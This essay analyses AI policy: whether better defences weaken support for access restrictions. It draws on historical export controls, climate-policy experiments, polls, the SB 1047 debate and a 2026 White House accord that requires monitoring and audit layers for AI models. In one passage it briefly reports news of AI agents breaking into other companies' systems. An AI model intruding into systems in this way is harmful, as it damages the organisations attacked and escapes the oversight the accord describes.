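All eight controls were American, and in five cases the Commerce Department made the decision or administered the control. Its job includes promoting trade, so commercial pressure was always likely to appear often in the table as a reason for relaxing controls. The three cases about computers and chips are very similar, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated cases would be. The controls were also chosen because they were famous and had been relaxed. A list of obscure controls might include more that officials dropped quietly because a defence had made them pointless.

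A list of relaxations also leaves out controls that were never relaxed, and the most useful example is smallpox. Since the 1980s only two laboratories, in the United States and Russia, have officially held the virus. The United States now has enough vaccine for its whole population, which is about as mature as a defence against one disease gets, at least in one country. Yet nobody has proposed giving the virus out more widely. Few people have a legitimate use for it, so in Anderljung and Hazell's terms the value of wider access is close to nothing, and even a much smaller risk isn't worth taking. Better defences seem to loosen a control only when someone also wants the technology enough to ask for access, as many people do with AI models.

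Several causes usually act together, and eight cases are too few to separate them. For GPS, regional jamming, a growing market and a favourable threat assessment all came within a few years, as the deliberate degradation of the civilian signal was losing its effect. Isolating the effect of defences would require pairs of controls under similar commercial pressure, one with good defences behind it and one without. The closest comparisons with GPS are computers and encryption. Officials relaxed controls on both under strong industry pressure, before any defence had matured, which suggests that such pressure is often enough.

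Officials' stated reasons for relaxing a control may not be their real motives, as GAO's work on computers shows. But any bias probably inflates the count of cases in which defences had matured, because an official about to loosen a control would like to tell the public that the country can now cope with misuse. Clinton could say so about GPS. For computers, the law required the president to assess the effect on national security, and GAO found that the assessments were missing or thin.

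These cases do not refute the claim that access can be loosened safely once defences mature, though governments have seldom done it that way. The decision to stop degrading GPS signals is some evidence that it works, since there has been no sign that the harm the degradation was meant to prevent has occurred on a scale that made Washington regret the decision. The cases are more worrying for anyone who plans to relax AI restrictions only when hospitals are ready, because customers, competitors and open-weight models will probably force the decision earlier. If so, the deadline for hardening will depend on how quickly other models match the restricted one and on developers' commercial schedules.

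### Relaxations that governments took back

Governments have tightened controls again several times. Britain restored its airport limit on liquids in 2024, and in June 2026 Washington suspended two Anthropic models that customers were already using. After computer export controls were relaxed in 1996, Congress required exporters to give notice before selling fast machines to countries such as Russia and China, including some machines below the limit the president had set for civilian buyers. One reason was that the American company Silicon Graphics had sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, for which it later pleaded guilty. Later presidents raised the limits again.

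The diffusion rule is the clearest recent example. The government announced it would replace the rule, then took eighteen months to do so. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips rented them in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the list of importers (The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster*). The restriction on sales had shifted demand to other countries, much as metal detectors once led hijackers to turn to kidnapping.

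A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, but adds a licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Companies also need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides Chinese customers with more than a set amount of computing power, equal to roughly 570 chips at the top of the performance range in the January rule. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

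The new rule may be open to legal challenge because BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its authority, and it had asked Congress for a law to change that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also suggests that the government was split, since the announcement says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Congress may settle the matter. Several bills would let it block chip licences, require location tracking, or ban renting chips to Chinese companies abroad.

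The H200 policy may follow. Jensen Huang, who lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November, admitted under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, but said the company had obeyed the law. The Straits Times also cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist.

Officials can refuse the next export licence within a day, but the chips already in Chinese data centres will stay there. Computers exported in the 1990s also stayed abroad, and GAO found that the United States couldn't monitor how buyers in countries such as China used many of them.

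## Surveys and experiments on whether protection weakens support for restrictions

In the eight historical cases, governments usually relaxed controls under commercial pressure before any defence had matured. Hardening could add to that pressure if it makes people feel safe too early. For example, if a government announces a large fund for hospital cybersecurity, voters who had worried about AI-assisted attacks may assume the problem is being handled, and a legislator who had planned to vote for AI licensing may hear less from those voters about it.

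Protection can lead individuals to take more risks, which is called risk compensation. For example, a clerk may open attachments more freely because the hospital has good backups. Protection can also weaken political support for restrictions without making anyone careless. A fund for hardening targets competes with licensing for ministers' money and time. It may also push the threat out of the news and let companies that dislike licensing argue that it is no longer needed. Researchers have studied risk compensation in drivers for fifty years, but have studied how protection affects voters' support for restrictions for little more than ten, and have hardly studied its effect on legislatures.

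### Safer cars and faster drivers

The economist Sam Peltzman made the claim about individuals famous. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, set out to rebut a version in which drivers have a "demand for risk". When the government makes their cars safer, they use up the extra safety by driving more dangerously, so fewer people die inside cars and more die outside them. The abstract of Peltzman (1975), *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, more cautiously describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

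Later researchers reran the test and mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. But Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most earlier tests had found some offsetting, and that those tests used aggregate data, which makes it hard to separate a change in driving from other changes in the same years.

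Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test because American states passed them at different times. Belts don't protect pedestrians, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths among people outside cars should rise with belt use. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, ran this test on data from every state and found no significant support for the theory that drivers compensate for belts by driving less carefully. They also found that belts reduce deaths overall, though by much less than the US road safety agency had estimated. A 2023 reassessment with data up to 2019, summarised by FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, links the stricter laws to 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

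An offset big enough to cancel that gain would be hard to miss. In a hypothetical country where 1,000 people a year die in cars and 250 die outside them, a 7% cut in deaths in cars saves 70 people. Deaths outside cars would have to rise by 28% to cancel it. An offset of perhaps five or ten deaths could easily go unnoticed.

Risk compensation seems to be stronger among people who gain a lot from taking risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One, where drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. The drivers responded more strongly to changes that made a crash easier to survive. Offline backups make a cyberattack easier for a hospital to survive, so a hospital that saves money by patching late might patch even later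 once it has them.

Most voters gain nothing directly by dropping their support for AI licensing, unlike a racing driver, who gains speed by taking a risk. Those who want the restricted model, such as companies and some researchers, do gain. If protection weakens support for restrictions, it will probably do so among them first.

### Learning about adaptation

Climate policy is the closest subject on which researchers have tested voters. Bernardi and colleagues compare cutting emissions to restricting access, and adapting to a warmer climate to hardening. Environmentalists long worried that talk of adaptation, such as building sea walls, would weaken support for cutting emissions.

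Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people a news article about an irrigation technology. One version presented the technology as more efficient, another as a way to cut emissions, and a third as protection against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority, and were more willing to subsidise the technology, than moderates who read the other versions. A second experiment, about air conditioning in public buildings, didn't reproduce the result. Neither experiment produced evidence that discussing adaptation reduces support for cutting emissions.

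Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, surveyed 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers about cover crops, which farmers plant to protect the soil. One group watched a video presenting the crops as a way to adapt to climate change, another watched one presenting them as a way to cut emissions, and a control group watched neither. The adaptation video increased support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions, while the emissions video had no significant effect. Neither video changed how many farmers applied for the cover-crop subsidy that autumn. Only 369 farmers answered everything needed for the main analysis. Cover crops also store carbon, so the adaptation video may have promoted a measure that both adapts to climate change and limits it, whereas most hardening protects targets without reducing the threat.

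Byfuglien and colleagues also review earlier work. In a 2014 study by Evans and others, answering questions about sea-level rise and local defences made people more willing to cut their own emissions. Urban and others ran five experiments in four countries, and in two of them, thinking about adaptation first improved attitudes to cutting emissions. Byfuglien and colleagues mention the increase in support that Carrico found but not the failure to repeat it, so the literature may look more encouraging than it is. Learning about adaptation seems to change little in most cases and occasionally raise support, probably because describing a defence reminds people of the danger.

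### Learning about a technological fix

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, most often by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It is a harder test than adaptation because it sounds like a substitute for cutting emissions.

Merk et al. (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, tested this with real money. They gave 658 Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, at €1 per 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Everyone read about climate change. One group also read about aerosol injection (spraying particles), and another read a longer text on future warming, to check whether length alone had an effect. On average, the group that read only the basic text bought 4.00 offsets, the group with the longer text 4.22, and the group that read about aerosol injection 4.59.

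The raw differences were not significant. After adjusting for other factors, Merk et al. estimated that learning about spraying led to a significant increase in purchases of about 0.8 offsets. The adjustment is open to doubt because some of those factors, such as a sense of moral obligation, were measured after people read the text. Merk et al. also excluded nearly half of those who finished the survey, mostly for answering too quickly. The unadjusted figures still count against the worry, since their margins of error suggest that a fall in purchases of more than about 3% is unlikely.

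Other experiments on solar geoengineering mostly found no effect. In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024), Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo measured the opinions, donations and petition clicks of 2,284 Americans and found no significant change in any of them. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* reports a game in which groups had to avert a shared disaster, and it also found no sign that the technology reduced efforts to cut emissions.

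Support for restrictions has fallen in some experiments. In 2017 Campbell-Arvai and colleagues gave 984 Americans information about ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Reading about machines that capture it, or about removal in general, made climate change seem less threatening, which lowered support for cutting emissions. This indirect effect was stronger among conservatives, and in some cases a separate increase in support partly offset it. Reading about planting forests didn't make climate change seem less threatening, and it increased support among conservatives.

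Members of the same team then ran two more experiments on whether telling people about heatwaves and floods at the same time changes the effect. The results were mixed, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy*. In an earlier study of solar geoengineering, a very optimistic description implying that little else would be needed reduced support for cutting emissions, but a more moderate one did not.

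People therefore seem to relax when someone tells them that a problem is nearly solved, but not when they merely learn that a defence exists. The increase in offset purchases in the German experiment is probably the least relevant result for AI. Merk et al. think it happened because the spraying itself alarmed people, but hardening measures such as hospital backups are reassuring and unlikely to frighten anyone into supporting AI licensing. The adaptation experiments are a better guide, and they suggest that hardening would have almost no effect on support for restrictions as long as officials don't overstate the protection it gives.

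### Dividing a fixed budget

Most of these experiments asked whether people still supported one measure after hearing about another, without making them choose. In *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024) did make people choose, giving 2,182 Germans €10 to divide between cutting emissions worldwide and adapting to climate change in Germany, after showing them information about climate risks.

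A stronger sense of near-term danger from climate change in Germany led participants, mainly older ones, to shift money towards adaptation. A stronger sense of long-term danger to the whole world led participants, mainly younger ones, to shift it towards cutting emissions. Heckenhahn and colleagues warn that campaigns about local damage may therefore push people towards adaptation. Similarly, news that a gang has attacked a nearby hospital might lead people to favour better hospital security over controls on a distant AI company.

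The design guarantees some competition, since each euro spent on one purpose is unavailable for the other. Heckenhahn and colleagues call the two substitutes because both reduce climate damage, but that doesn't show that more of one lowers the benefit of the other. AI restrictions and hardening probably also compete less for public money than the experiment implies. A licensing office needs some officials and testers, while hospitals need new machines, and developers and their customers bear much of the cost of a restriction. The two may still compete for legislators' time, which may be scarcer than money.

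Support for restrictions can also fall without any change in people's feelings. *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2021) points out that in the computer models researchers use to plan a low-carbon economy, carbon removal often replaces emission cuts in both the near and long term. A planner who expects cheap removal in 2050 has less reason to pay for cuts now, and if the removal never arrives, the cuts come too late. A government that loosened an AI restriction in 2027 because hospitals had promised to replace their old computers by 2030 would run the same risk.

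Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, argue that separate legal requirements for cutting and for removing emissions could help stop one from delaying the other. *Beyond 'doing both'* (2026) argues that the phrase "we need to do both" sounds empty when nobody explains how, and does little to prevent delay. Several proposals for AI also recommend restriction and resilience together. By the same reasoning, they would need a separate target for each, so that progress on patches could not count towards a licensing duty.

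### What Americans want for AI

Polls find strong support for controlling AI. In December 2025, eight in ten voters favored developing AI carefully over advancing it rapidly to compete with countries like China (Fox News, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In May 2026, 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Fox News, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

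In a September survey of 2,051 adults, most worried that AI models acting on their own would harm people, and even more worried that people would use them to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that more respondents wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, though very few wanted to stop it. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents, including majorities in every party group, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

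Support for control stayed high while Glasswing and Daybreak were hardening software, with no obvious sign of complacency. But probably few people outside the industry had heard of either programme, and news reports in the same months described AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. The pollsters also asked different questions, so their figures can't show a trend.

The poll questions don't separate restrictions from hardening either. Fox News asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation, and someone who wants better hospital security but no licensing could pick protecting the public. A pollster would have to offer both measures to learn whether people would trade one for the other.

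Support for AI regulation seems to depend on how dangerous people think AI is. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in seven countries in which people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews earlier studies and finds that support tends to rise when people learn about specific risks. If hardening makes AI seem less dangerous, support for restrictions could therefore fall, as happened with carbon removal. But a campaign for hospital security also has to explain what it protects against, which could raise support.

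The closest experiment on AI was about protecting the model itself from harm. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to imagine working at a company whose largest model had feelings. On a scale from opposition (−2) to support (2), people told that nothing protected the model from painful experiences averaged −0.70, while those told that safeguards existed averaged 0.25. This large shift suggests that people worry less about an AI system when they hear that someone has dealt with the particular harm they have in mind. But the experiment did not ask about restricting attackers' access.

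### An experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published experiment on whether learning about defences lowers support for restrictions on AI misuse. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap to run. The main difficulty is that describing a defence also describes a threat, so researchers would need to separate the effect of alarm from the effect of reassurance. They could do this by randomly assigning participants to four groups.

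| Group | What its members read | What the comparison with the group above measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about attacks | – |
| 2 | How gangs use AI to attack hospitals | Alarm |
| 3 | The same, plus a programme of patches and backups | Reassurance from learning that a defence exists |
| 4 | The same, plus an official's claim that most attacks now fail | Reassurance from a confident claim |

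All participants would then say how dangerous they think AI misuse is and whether they support particular restrictions, such as licences for developers or a delay before a company publishes a model's weights. Because people can state an opinion without giving anything up, participants could also divide a sum of money between enforcing the restrictions and securing hospitals, and choose whether to sign a petition. A fifth group could read about the threat and a new licensing law, to test whether restrictions lower support for spending on hospital security. Urban and others found no effect in that direction for climate policy.

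If 70% of the second group supported licensing, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of five points. That is about 5,500 people across the four groups, nearly three times as many as CBS News surveyed. A smaller experiment that found no effect could have missed a fall of five points, which could decide a close vote.

### Voters and legislatures

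Even a perfect survey experiment would only measure what people think a few minutes after reading a short text, whereas a legislature deals with the issue for years, with lobbyists, rival bills and a limited number of committee hearings. Merk et al. say that their result doesn't show whether policymakers or interest groups would reduce their efforts.

Markusson et al. note that the climate debate about such delay has been mostly abstract, with few studies of how it would happen. Restrictions can also be loosened while public opinion holds steady, since voters often take no part in the decision. A public survey in 2002 would not have predicted that year's relaxation of computer export controls, which the industry had asked for.

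The worry that protection weakens support for restrictions may itself affect policy. In games run by Andrews, Delton and Kline in 2022, players who had to make policy decisions expected others to make less effort if a technological fix became available. This discouraged them from using the fix, although there was no sign that players did make less effort. A minister who refuses to fund hospital security for fear of weakening the case for AI licensing could make the same mistake, leaving hospitals exposed to avoid an effect that experiments have rarely found.

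Researchers could learn more from what legislatures do by studying grants that guarantee every American state a minimum share, like the one Bier criticised. These grants give small states more money per person for reasons unrelated to their views on AI. That matters because a government alarmed about AI is likely to both harden targets and restrict access, so simply comparing governments by how much they spend on hardening would mislead. If states with more hardening money per person later passed weaker AI laws than similar states with less, that would be evidence that protection weakens support for restrictions. There are only fifty states, though, and small ones differ from large ones in many other ways, so only a strong effect would be detectable.

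## What companies and critics say about resilience in place of regulation

Hardening could weaken AI restrictions without changing any voter's mind, because a company that dislikes licensing can tell legislators that better defences make it unnecessary. Letters, essays and signed agreements show who has argued this and whether they also accepted rules on AI developers. They are good evidence of what someone was willing to say in public on a given date, but they can't prove a motive or that a letter changed a vote.

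Access restrictions are only one kind of rule on developers. A law that makes a company publish its safety plans or hire an auditor doesn't restrict who can get the model, though it may push the company to improve its safeguards.

### The scholarly case for resilience first

Outside industry, the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the main defences against misuse have to be downstream of the model, because the user's intent is rarely clear from the request. A marketing department and a criminal targeting a hospital clerk both ask for a persuasive email, and a filter strict enough to stop the criminal would also stop the marketers. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely instead on email scanners, browser warnings and secure operating systems, and in biology on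 checks when someone buys materials.

Email is a favourable example for them. Someone who asks how to grow a dangerous virus reveals much more about the possible harm than someone who asks for an email, so a filter can do more there, although some virologists have good reasons to ask.

They also think restrictions can weaken hardening. If licensing left only a few developers, many organisations would build on the same model, and a flaw in it could expose them all, much as worms once spread among Windows computers. Defenders could lose tools for finding flaws in their own systems, while determined attackers trained their own models. And a government that relied on controlling models might neglect to protect the systems that criminals attack.

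Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first because they consider the risk from AI too uncertain. Experts disagree about how dangerous AI will become, and the two think numerical estimates of the risk have no sound basis. They therefore prefer policies that would help no matter which experts are right. Offline backups protect a hospital from human criminals even if AI adds nothing to the threat, whereas a licensing law is justified only if the models are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

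Yet they accept some rules on developers. Their list of resilience measures includes transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers. It also includes open model releases, which they recommend only cautiously because open models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

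Some critics reject Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI is a normal technology but support their policy of resilience. *AI is not normal technology* suggests that the policy may be right because AI is so unusual, since slowing down defenders would then be especially dangerous. So the case for hardening doesn't depend on AI being an ordinary technology, though the case for doing without restrictions might.

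### What makes an intervention extraordinary

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reply to the writer Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be.

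The next table applies their test to four measures. They don't classify these four themselves.

| Measure | Restricts before demonstrated harm | Burdens people not responsible | Bypasses normal lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order suspending two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A law licensing AI developers | Yes | Yes | No |
| A law requiring all DNA suppliers to screen orders | Yes | Yes | No |
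| Grants for hospital security | No | No | No |

A DNA-screening law and a licensing law score the same on the test, even though Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening as part of resilience, so the test doesn't distinguish hardening from access restrictions. They also ask whether a less restrictive alternative exists. That question probably distinguishes the two laws better, because checking DNA orders interferes with far fewer people than controlling a general-purpose model.

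They don't object to every restriction. They rate voluntary testing of models before release as only mildly extraordinary, and say it could give defenders time to prepare. They consider chip export controls a modest step but a poor way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They worry about escalation, because anyone who wants to keep a capability scarce will have to deal with open-weight models next. They ask advocates of restriction to say in advance whether they would ban those models, require approval for every release, or limit where researchers can work.

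One of their historical examples is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Its first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that Congress passed punished misuse instead of restricting access, and covered only people who knowingly helped a crime with their instructions.

### Who would deliver the resilience

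The weakest point in the argument is that hardening a country requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to help thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies. Narayanan and Kapoor raise this problem themselves, describing American government as "hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism". A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, which makes restriction tempting even when it works less well.

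They conclude that policymakers will either invest heavily in resilience or have to take harsher and less effective measures later. This treats resilience and restrictions as substitutes, so restrictions keep their value if the government doesn't deliver the hardening. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to repair normal policymaking, because the next technology will need it too, but that repair would do little to protect a hospital that has to wait ten years for it.

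Recent events support their doubts about the government. Chinese hackers broke into several American telephone companies and in some cases went unnoticed for years. The Federal Communications Commission later dropped its cybersecurity rules for those companies as "unlawful and ineffective" and accepted promises from individual companies instead, according to the Daily Herald. The administration also made cuts at CISA, the federal agency for cyber defence. A senior official denied that defences had weakened and said that the agency had drifted from its mission.

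### What opponents of SB 1047 asked for

Industry made a detailed case against rules on models in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor. An earlier version would also have required them to certify the model's risks under penalty of perjury, but amendments removed this in mid-August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

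Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener that existing laws already forbid bioweapons and large cyberattacks. It objected to "targeting AI technology—rather than penalizing bad conduct". The firm warned that hackers could exploit a mandatory shutdown switch and predicted that the bill's thresholds would soon cover startups, just as the 1990s limits on computer exports would now cover a smartphone. It endorsed no specific rule on developers.

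The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes Meta, recommended "refocusing regulatory attention from model development to model applications". In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, it also asked legislators, if they kept the bill's structure, to limit developers' duties to cases where the developer still has control and to add exceptions for open-source models. These changes would have reduced developers' duties for models that cannot be recalled once released.

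Andreessen Horowitz pointed legislators to criminal law, and the AI Alliance proposed rules on how people use models. Both would do little to protect the hospital in the earlier example, because the gang was already breaking the law and punishment deters it only if the police can find it. Neither text proposes hardening targets, so these opponents weren't arguing in 2024 that hardening could replace rules on models, though their texts could have been used to support that argument.

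Some opponents did not represent AI companies. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill's duties, and that the bill neglected present harms such as discrimination. She supported its protections for whistleblowers. The column *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* also called for rules on applications instead of technology, but it welcomed a watermarking standard for AI output, which is itself a rule on developers.

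The large developers split over California's AI safety bill. Meta objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill but supported federal regulation in general terms, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that rules on frontier models belonged at the federal level (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*). Wiener replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill (Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain.

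OpenAI risked little by taking this position at the time, since Congress wasn't close to passing such a law. The position may still have been sincere, because a company can prefer one federal rule to fifty state rules and also benefit from the delay.

### Self-interest on both sides

Critics accused the opponents of SB 1047 of protecting their money. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* quotes a letter in which former OpenAI employees wrote of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Andreessen Horowitz set up a website with a ready-made letter for voters to send their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

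The startup accelerator Y Combinator organised another letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Lovely calls this flatly untrue in *Lies and deception*. In its own letter, which predates the mid-August amendments, Andreessen Horowitz argues that officers who certify a model's risks could face perjury charges, but concedes that perjury in California requires a willing act and knowledge of the facts. Failing to foresee a misuse would not meet that standard, which supports Lovely's view.

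Narayanan and Kapoor say that some of the bill's opponents were self-interested companies, but that many of the scholars who opposed it believed the government was exceeding its authority. This is their impression from experience, and nobody can check it from the letters. The letters also can't show why Newsom vetoed the bill. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, describes the venture capitalists' campaign as successful, but Newsom had heard from both sides.

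Other critics accuse the companies that support rules of self-interest. Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors, so a costly rule may keep smaller rivals out of the market. Andreessen Horowitz made this argument in 2024. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The commission is also investigating several AI companies.

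In 2024, Senator Scott Wiener answered that his bill didn't cover startups. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this because the bill also covered some companies that modify other developers' models. Wiener's office later defended his next bill, SB 53, as a way to create a level playing field by making the companies' voluntary commitments binding on everyone. This is a good answer to the charge that only careful companies bear the cost, but companies that already comply would still gain an advantage over those that don't. A rule can both protect large developers from competition and reduce misuse, so the fact that a supporter profits from it doesn't show that the rule fails to reduce misuse.

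### Developers that now back rules

In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, and OpenAI asked him in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* to align the state's rules with federal and global safety guidelines. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 813 and AB 1405, two California bills about outside checks on AI. California has since enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

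Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. A few days later Amodei called on the industry to pace the development of its most advanced models, and Altman agreed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over the alleged coordination. Support for pacing therefore carries a legal risk as well as a possible commercial benefit.

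These positions are strong evidence against the claim that AI companies as a group want resilience in place of regulation, but weaker evidence that they want access restrictions. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its own policy without limiting who may use the model, and slower development delays a capability for everyone, including defenders. A company could support all of these measures and still oppose a law requiring it to refuse certain customers.

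### Who pays for hardening

OpenAI's resilience funding comes from two separate pledges of $1 billion. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year on AI resilience, medical research, jobs and community programmes. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the resilience programme includes safer models, safer tools for young users, and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats. Only the biological work is clearly hardening, and the foundation didn't initially say how much money that work would get.

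The pledge is still a large increase over the foundation's 2024 grants, which came to $7.6 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The article also reports that an earlier promise of $25 billion had no time frame. By December the foundation had $167 billion in assets, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI Foundation becomes largest U.S. charity with $167 billion in assets* (2026), which cites the New York Times. A billion dollars is about 0.6% of that, although most of the assets are shares in OpenAI and would take time to sell.

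The company made the second pledge in September, for the cyber defence of essential services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) lists AI tools, training and technical help, offered first to American operators. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes the money as subsidised access to OpenAI's own tools. If running those tools costs OpenAI 40 cents per dollar it normally charges (an invented figure), the pledge would cost the company $400 million and might win it customers.

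Subsidised tools help a power company that has engineers to act on the results. The subsidies don't pay for more reviewers and maintainers, whose shortage slowed patching in 2026, or for replacing hospitals' old machines. Hospitals, utilities and taxpayers pay most of the remaining cost of hardening.

Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience puts no costs on AI companies, which also gives those companies a reason to prefer it. A hospital has a reason to prefer restrictions on the model, which would protect it without using its budget. OpenAI has funded defenders and called for binding rules in the same year, so its documents present hardening as an addition to rules. A pledge of cash for maintainers' salaries would be better evidence of OpenAI's commitment to hardening than discounts on its own products.

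### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement one page long. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical threats and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
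- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

President Trump called the agreement morally binding. Crowell & Moring notes that the signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to make the steps law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making them law.

The accord replaces binding rules on models with voluntary ones, at least for now. It doesn't require anyone to patch software or screen DNA orders. It also doesn't specify which customers may use a model, so it is closer to an internal audit than an access restriction. But audits could support gated access if auditors also tested customer checks and filters.

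Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, asks who will audit the auditors. She discloses in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that her firm sells this kind of assessment, so stricter requirements could bring it business. Her question is still a good one, and California's new validation process is one answer. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports another criticism, that Washington will depend on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems independently.

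Even a voluntary promise may have legal effects. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that such commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, including for companies that didn't sign. A hospital suing a developer after an attack might point out that the developer's competitors had promised to hire external auditors and the developer had none. According to Baker Botts, the administration's AI task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

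On 3 December the task force met the signatories, who agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that January date. In 2024 Meta and Lofgren objected that SB 1047 relied on standards that didn't exist. Under the accord, the companies are writing the standards that will govern them.

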